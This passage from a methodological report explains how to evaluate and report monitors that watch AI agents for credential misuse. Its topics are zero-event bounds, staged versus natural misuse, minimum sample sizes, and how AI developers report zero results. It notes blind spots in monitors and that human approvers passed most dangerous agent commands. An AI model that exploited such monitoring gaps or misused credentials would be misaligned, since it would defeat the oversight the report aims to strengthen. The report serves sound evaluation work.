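| Verdict | The monitor can catch some forms of misuse. Its recall in real use is unknown. |
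| What would change it | More scenarios, especially with open logins, or any natural misuse |

The description of the missed run may be the most useful line for the developer, who can test that weakness further without waiting for a precise recall. The summary becomes:

> No natural misuse occurred in 2,000 test runs, so nobody knows how much of it the monitor would catch. The monitor caught seven of the eight misuses that engineers staged, but eight cases are too few to give a reliable rate even for staged misuse. At 10,000 runs a day, it raises about 70 false alarms. A decision to deploy the agent should not depend on the monitor catching misuse.

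### Sentences that claim too much

Most faulty sentences in such reports start from a correct count and draw a conclusion that the count does not support.

| Unsound | Sound | Reason for the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor missed nothing. | No events occurred, so misses could not be measured. | Any monitor, including one that is switched off, misses nothing when there is nothing to miss. |
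| The agent does not misuse credentials. | Reviewers found no misuse in 2,000 runs, which puts the rate at 0.15% or less with 95% confidence. | A count of zero is compatible with a rate above zero. |
| The monitor is 99.3% accurate. | The monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 2,000 runs without misuse. | Accuracy on negatives contains no information about catching events. |
| All 14 alarms were false, so the monitor does not work. | All 14 alarms were false, as any alarm would be in runs without misuse. | The sample gave the monitor no chance to raise a correct alarm. |
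| The monitor has a recall of 87.5%. | The monitor caught seven of eight staged misuses. | The percentage hides both the small number and the fact that engineers staged the events. |
| There is a 95% chance that the event rate is below 0.15%. | If the event rate were above 0.15%, a sample this clean would have had less than a 5% chance. | A probability for the rate itself requires a prior. |
| The monitor raised no serious alerts, so nothing serious happened. | The monitor raised no serious alerts, and nobody read the runs without alerts. | Silence may mean that no events occurred or that the monitor missed them. |

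The last correction applies to any report on a monitor when nobody reviews the cases it did not flag, such as OpenAI's report of no top-severity alerts among its coding agents.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an audit of damage by AI agents, reports this kind of result briefly. For tasks with 0 damaging runs out of 8, it gives the count, an interval from 0 to 36.9%, and the words "no damage observed". Calling these tasks "safe" would have been wrong, because an agent that did damage in one run in five would still complete eight independent runs without damage about 17% of the time.

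*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) counts how often assistants verify that software is trustworthy before installing it. Anthropic's model Fable did so in 0 of 50 trials, with an upper limit of 7.1%. The paper also reports that Fable declined six of the trials and left two incomplete, so a reader who thinks refusals should not count can recalculate the limit for 44 trials, which is 8.0%. The comparison is labeled exploratory, meaning that it was not one of the main tests.

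### Minimum counts fixed in advance

The second report withholds AUROC because the evaluators had decided beforehand to publish it only with at least 20 positives. They had set minimums for recall and lead time as well:

| Measure | Minimum | What the minimum allows |
|---|---|---|
| Recall as a percentage in a summary | 29 positives | a claim of at least 90% recall, if the monitor catches them all |
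| AUROC | 20 positives | an interval of about ±0.09 at an AUROC of 0.9 |
| Median lead time | 6 detected events | a 95% interval that assumes nothing about the distribution |

When the test set has fewer positive events than the minimum for reporting recall, the evaluators still publish the number detected and its interval. Others can then combine the result, seven detected out of eight, with later tests of the same kind.

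Evaluators have to choose the minimums before they see the results, or they could publish good results from small samples and withhold bad ones. Suppose 20 developers each test a monitor on eight staged misuses, and every monitor has a true recall of 70%. Each monitor has about a 6% chance of catching all eight, but the chance that at least one does is about 70%. If developers published only perfect scores, readers would probably see a recall of 100% and none of the lower scores.

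Gao's test of agents that face planted instructions had 38 positive cases, two short of its minimum of 40. He labelled the result "support-insufficient" and did not add or rerun cases. His web-browsing test had 28 negatives, one short of its minimum of 29. Neither shortfall makes much statistical difference, since 38 cases give almost the same interval as 40. But a researcher who waives a minimum missed by two has no clear reason to enforce one missed by five.

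Gao also fixed in advance which claim each kind of evidence would support. The weakest claim is that a model's internal state contains information about the event. A stronger claim is that this information improves on a prediction from the visible text. The strongest is that the alarm works at its chosen threshold, which requires a minimum number of test cases, set beforehand. None of his four settings supported the strongest claim. In two of them, he ruled it out regardless of the number of cases because he had set no minimum before the test.

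A report that withholds many entries should give their number beside any average of the rest. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) applies this rule to its own audit of whether claims have sufficient evidence, because a rate can mean little when a large share of entries are "NA". For example, if 17 of 20 kinds of event had no positives, an average recall of 90% covers only the other three.

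### What medical reporting standards require

Medical researchers have a standard for reporting tests of diagnostic accuracy. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, list 30 items that every such study should report, and they describe the list as a minimum. They also consider most items useful for studies of monitoring, in which a test is supposed to detect or predict an adverse event. Several items match lines of the credential report:

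- the threshold, and whether the researchers specified it beforehand or explored several
- whether the people who assigned the labels knew the test's results
- the intended sample size and how the researchers determined it
- a cross-tabulation of test results against labels
- estimates of accuracy with their precision, such as 95% intervals

Two other items cover unclear results and missing data. An agent evaluator could use them to report runs that crashed or that reviewers could not label. None of the 30 items deals specifically with a study that has no positives, but the cross-tabulation would make the problem obvious because one row would be empty. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a version for diagnostic tests that use AI.

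Researchers often leave out the items that matter most here. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 accuracy studies published in *European Radiology* in 2015 and 2019. Nearly all named a measure of accuracy in the title or abstract, but fewer than 20% reported the intended sample size, and fewer than 20% gave the cross-tabulation. *Sample size and precision of estimates in studies of depression screening* reviewed 106 studies from 2018 to 2021. Only 34% gave reasonably accurate confidence intervals, the same share as in 2013 to 2015. The share that used an appropriate method to choose a sample size for the desired precision rose from 3% to 11%.

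A published checklist therefore does not ensure complete reports. A developer could do better by having the evaluation script print percentages only with their numerators and denominators.

### How AI developers report zeros

AI developers publish similar information in system cards and model cards, which describe a model's tests at release. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, October 2026) includes a small audit of how eight developers report zero or near-zero results, using one claim per developer from documents dated January 2025 to August 2026. Most of the claims concern whether a model can do something dangerous rather than whether a detector works, but a report of zero needs a denominator and a unit in both cases.

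| Developer and document | Claim | Denominator and unit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | no successful attempts | 10 attempts at one task |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no tasks solved | 4 tasks, up to 30 attempts each |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | no challenges solved | 13 challenges, 5 to 30 attempts each |
| Microsoft, Phi-4-Mini | 0% self-harm defect rate | not given |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | the model stays within the threshold | not given |
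| xAI, Grok 4 | capability below professional level | not given |
| Meta, Llama 4 | no plausible catastrophic risk enabled | not given |
| Mistral AI | no qualifying document found | none |

Three of the eight entries have a count and a unit, and the three units differ. The unit changes the upper bound that the zero-event formula gives. If four failed tasks are treated as a random sample of similar tasks, the upper bound on the share of such tasks the model solves is 53%. If all 120 attempts, 30 per task, are instead treated as independent, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 2.5%. Independence is doubtful, though, because attempts at the same task are likely to fail for the same reason. OpenAI's ten attempts were all at a single task, so they put no upper bound on the model's success rate on other tasks.

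Microsoft's 0% is harder to interpret because it is reported without a denominator. It could mean no defects in ten answers, which allows a true rate of up to 26%. If Microsoft rounded to whole percentages, it could also mean four defects in 1,000 answers. Singh points out that such a figure does not show that the count was zero.

The audit cannot show how common these omissions are. Singh chose one claim per developer by a rule that favoured early documents that reported a count and a zero or near-zero result. A developer who omits a denominator in one place may also give it elsewhere. For Mistral, he searched only 50 news posts. All seven documents he found date from before September 2025, so they do not show how developers write system cards for their current models.

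### Whether blank cells prevent comparison

People who buy or approve monitors may object that they need to compare several and cannot rank systems whose main measures are missing. They may add that the template puts honest developers at a disadvantage, because a developer who reports "not estimable" will look worse than a competitor who stages a few easy events and reports an AUROC of 0.99.

A substitute value such as 0.5 would not help compare monitors, because every monitor would get the same value. Even measured values are comparable only when evaluators used the same units, period, labels and scoring rule. In their audit of intrusion detectors, Moon and colleagues scored the same output from the MAGIC detector against two lists of attack labels. Its precision was 0.944 with one list and below 0.001 with the other.

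Agreeing on labels is not enough either, because precision also depends on how alarms are counted. For ThreaTrace, changing the list raised precision from 0.7% to 0.9% when the researchers counted only alarms on labelled items, but reduced it from 93.8% to 3.7% when they gave credit for near misses. Even with a full table of such figures, a buyer could easily rank the detectors wrongly.

Buyers can still compare monitors on the entries that have values. False-alarm rates are comparable if the monitors were run on the same 2,000 runs, and recalls on staged misuses are comparable if the monitors were also run on the same staged misuses. A buyer can therefore build a set of staged misuses, keep it secret from the developers, and run every monitor on it.

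The complaint about incentives is justified, and no wording will remove the problem. A buyer can reduce it by requiring a minimum number of positive events and a description of how the developer obtained them. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 on positive events of unknown origin would then fail the requirement, as would a monitor with no AUROC.

### Deciding when recall is unknown

A decision-maker can start by assuming that the monitor catches nothing, so that all of the 15 possible misuses a day go unnoticed. If that is acceptable, the agents can run without any evidence about recall. Suppose instead that the developer can tolerate only three. Several actions would bring the upper limit down to that number:

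| Action | Cost | What the limit of three depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the agents to 2,000 runs a day | four-fifths of the agents' work | the existing event-rate bound |
| Read 8,000 more runs and find no misuse | about 1,300 hours of reading | a new bound of 0.03% from 10,000 clean runs |
| Stage 22 new misuses and have the monitor catch at least 21 | about a month of engineering | the existing bound, and a recall of at least 80% that carries over to natural misuse |

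Staging misuses is the cheapest way to keep the agents working at full volume, but it helps only if the detector's recall on staged misuse also holds for natural misuse. It also combines two bounds, each with a 5% chance of error, so the combined chance can be as high as 10%. A developer who doubts that staged and natural misuse are alike should restrict the agents' use or pay for the reading. Both options still require the agents' tasks to resemble those in the test.

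Safeguards can help whatever the recall is. When the evidence does not support an alarm policy, Gao recommends least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires, and escalation, which passes uncertain cases to a person. For the credential monitor, limiting access is the best first step, because an agent that cannot reach other people's credentials cannot misuse them, even if the monitor is useless. Escalation is less dependable, because the people who approved actions in Anthropic's experiment let most dangerous commands through. The effect of limiting access on the event rate is unknown until the evaluators test again, so they should not count it towards the limit of three before then.

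For some events, even one occurrence would be unacceptable. To show with 95% confidence that an event happens in fewer than one in a million runs, reviewers would have to read about three million runs without finding the event. A developer who can neither do that nor establish recall in another way should not cite the monitor as a reason for releasing the agent.

Whether to keep the monitor is a separate decision, which the first test can help the developer make. The monitor takes about 12 hours of review a day and can catch at most about 15 misuses. If preventing 15 misuses would not be worth 12 hours of review, the developer can drop the monitor without measuring recall. Otherwise, the developer still needs a recall estimate to know whether the monitor catches enough misuses to justify the work.
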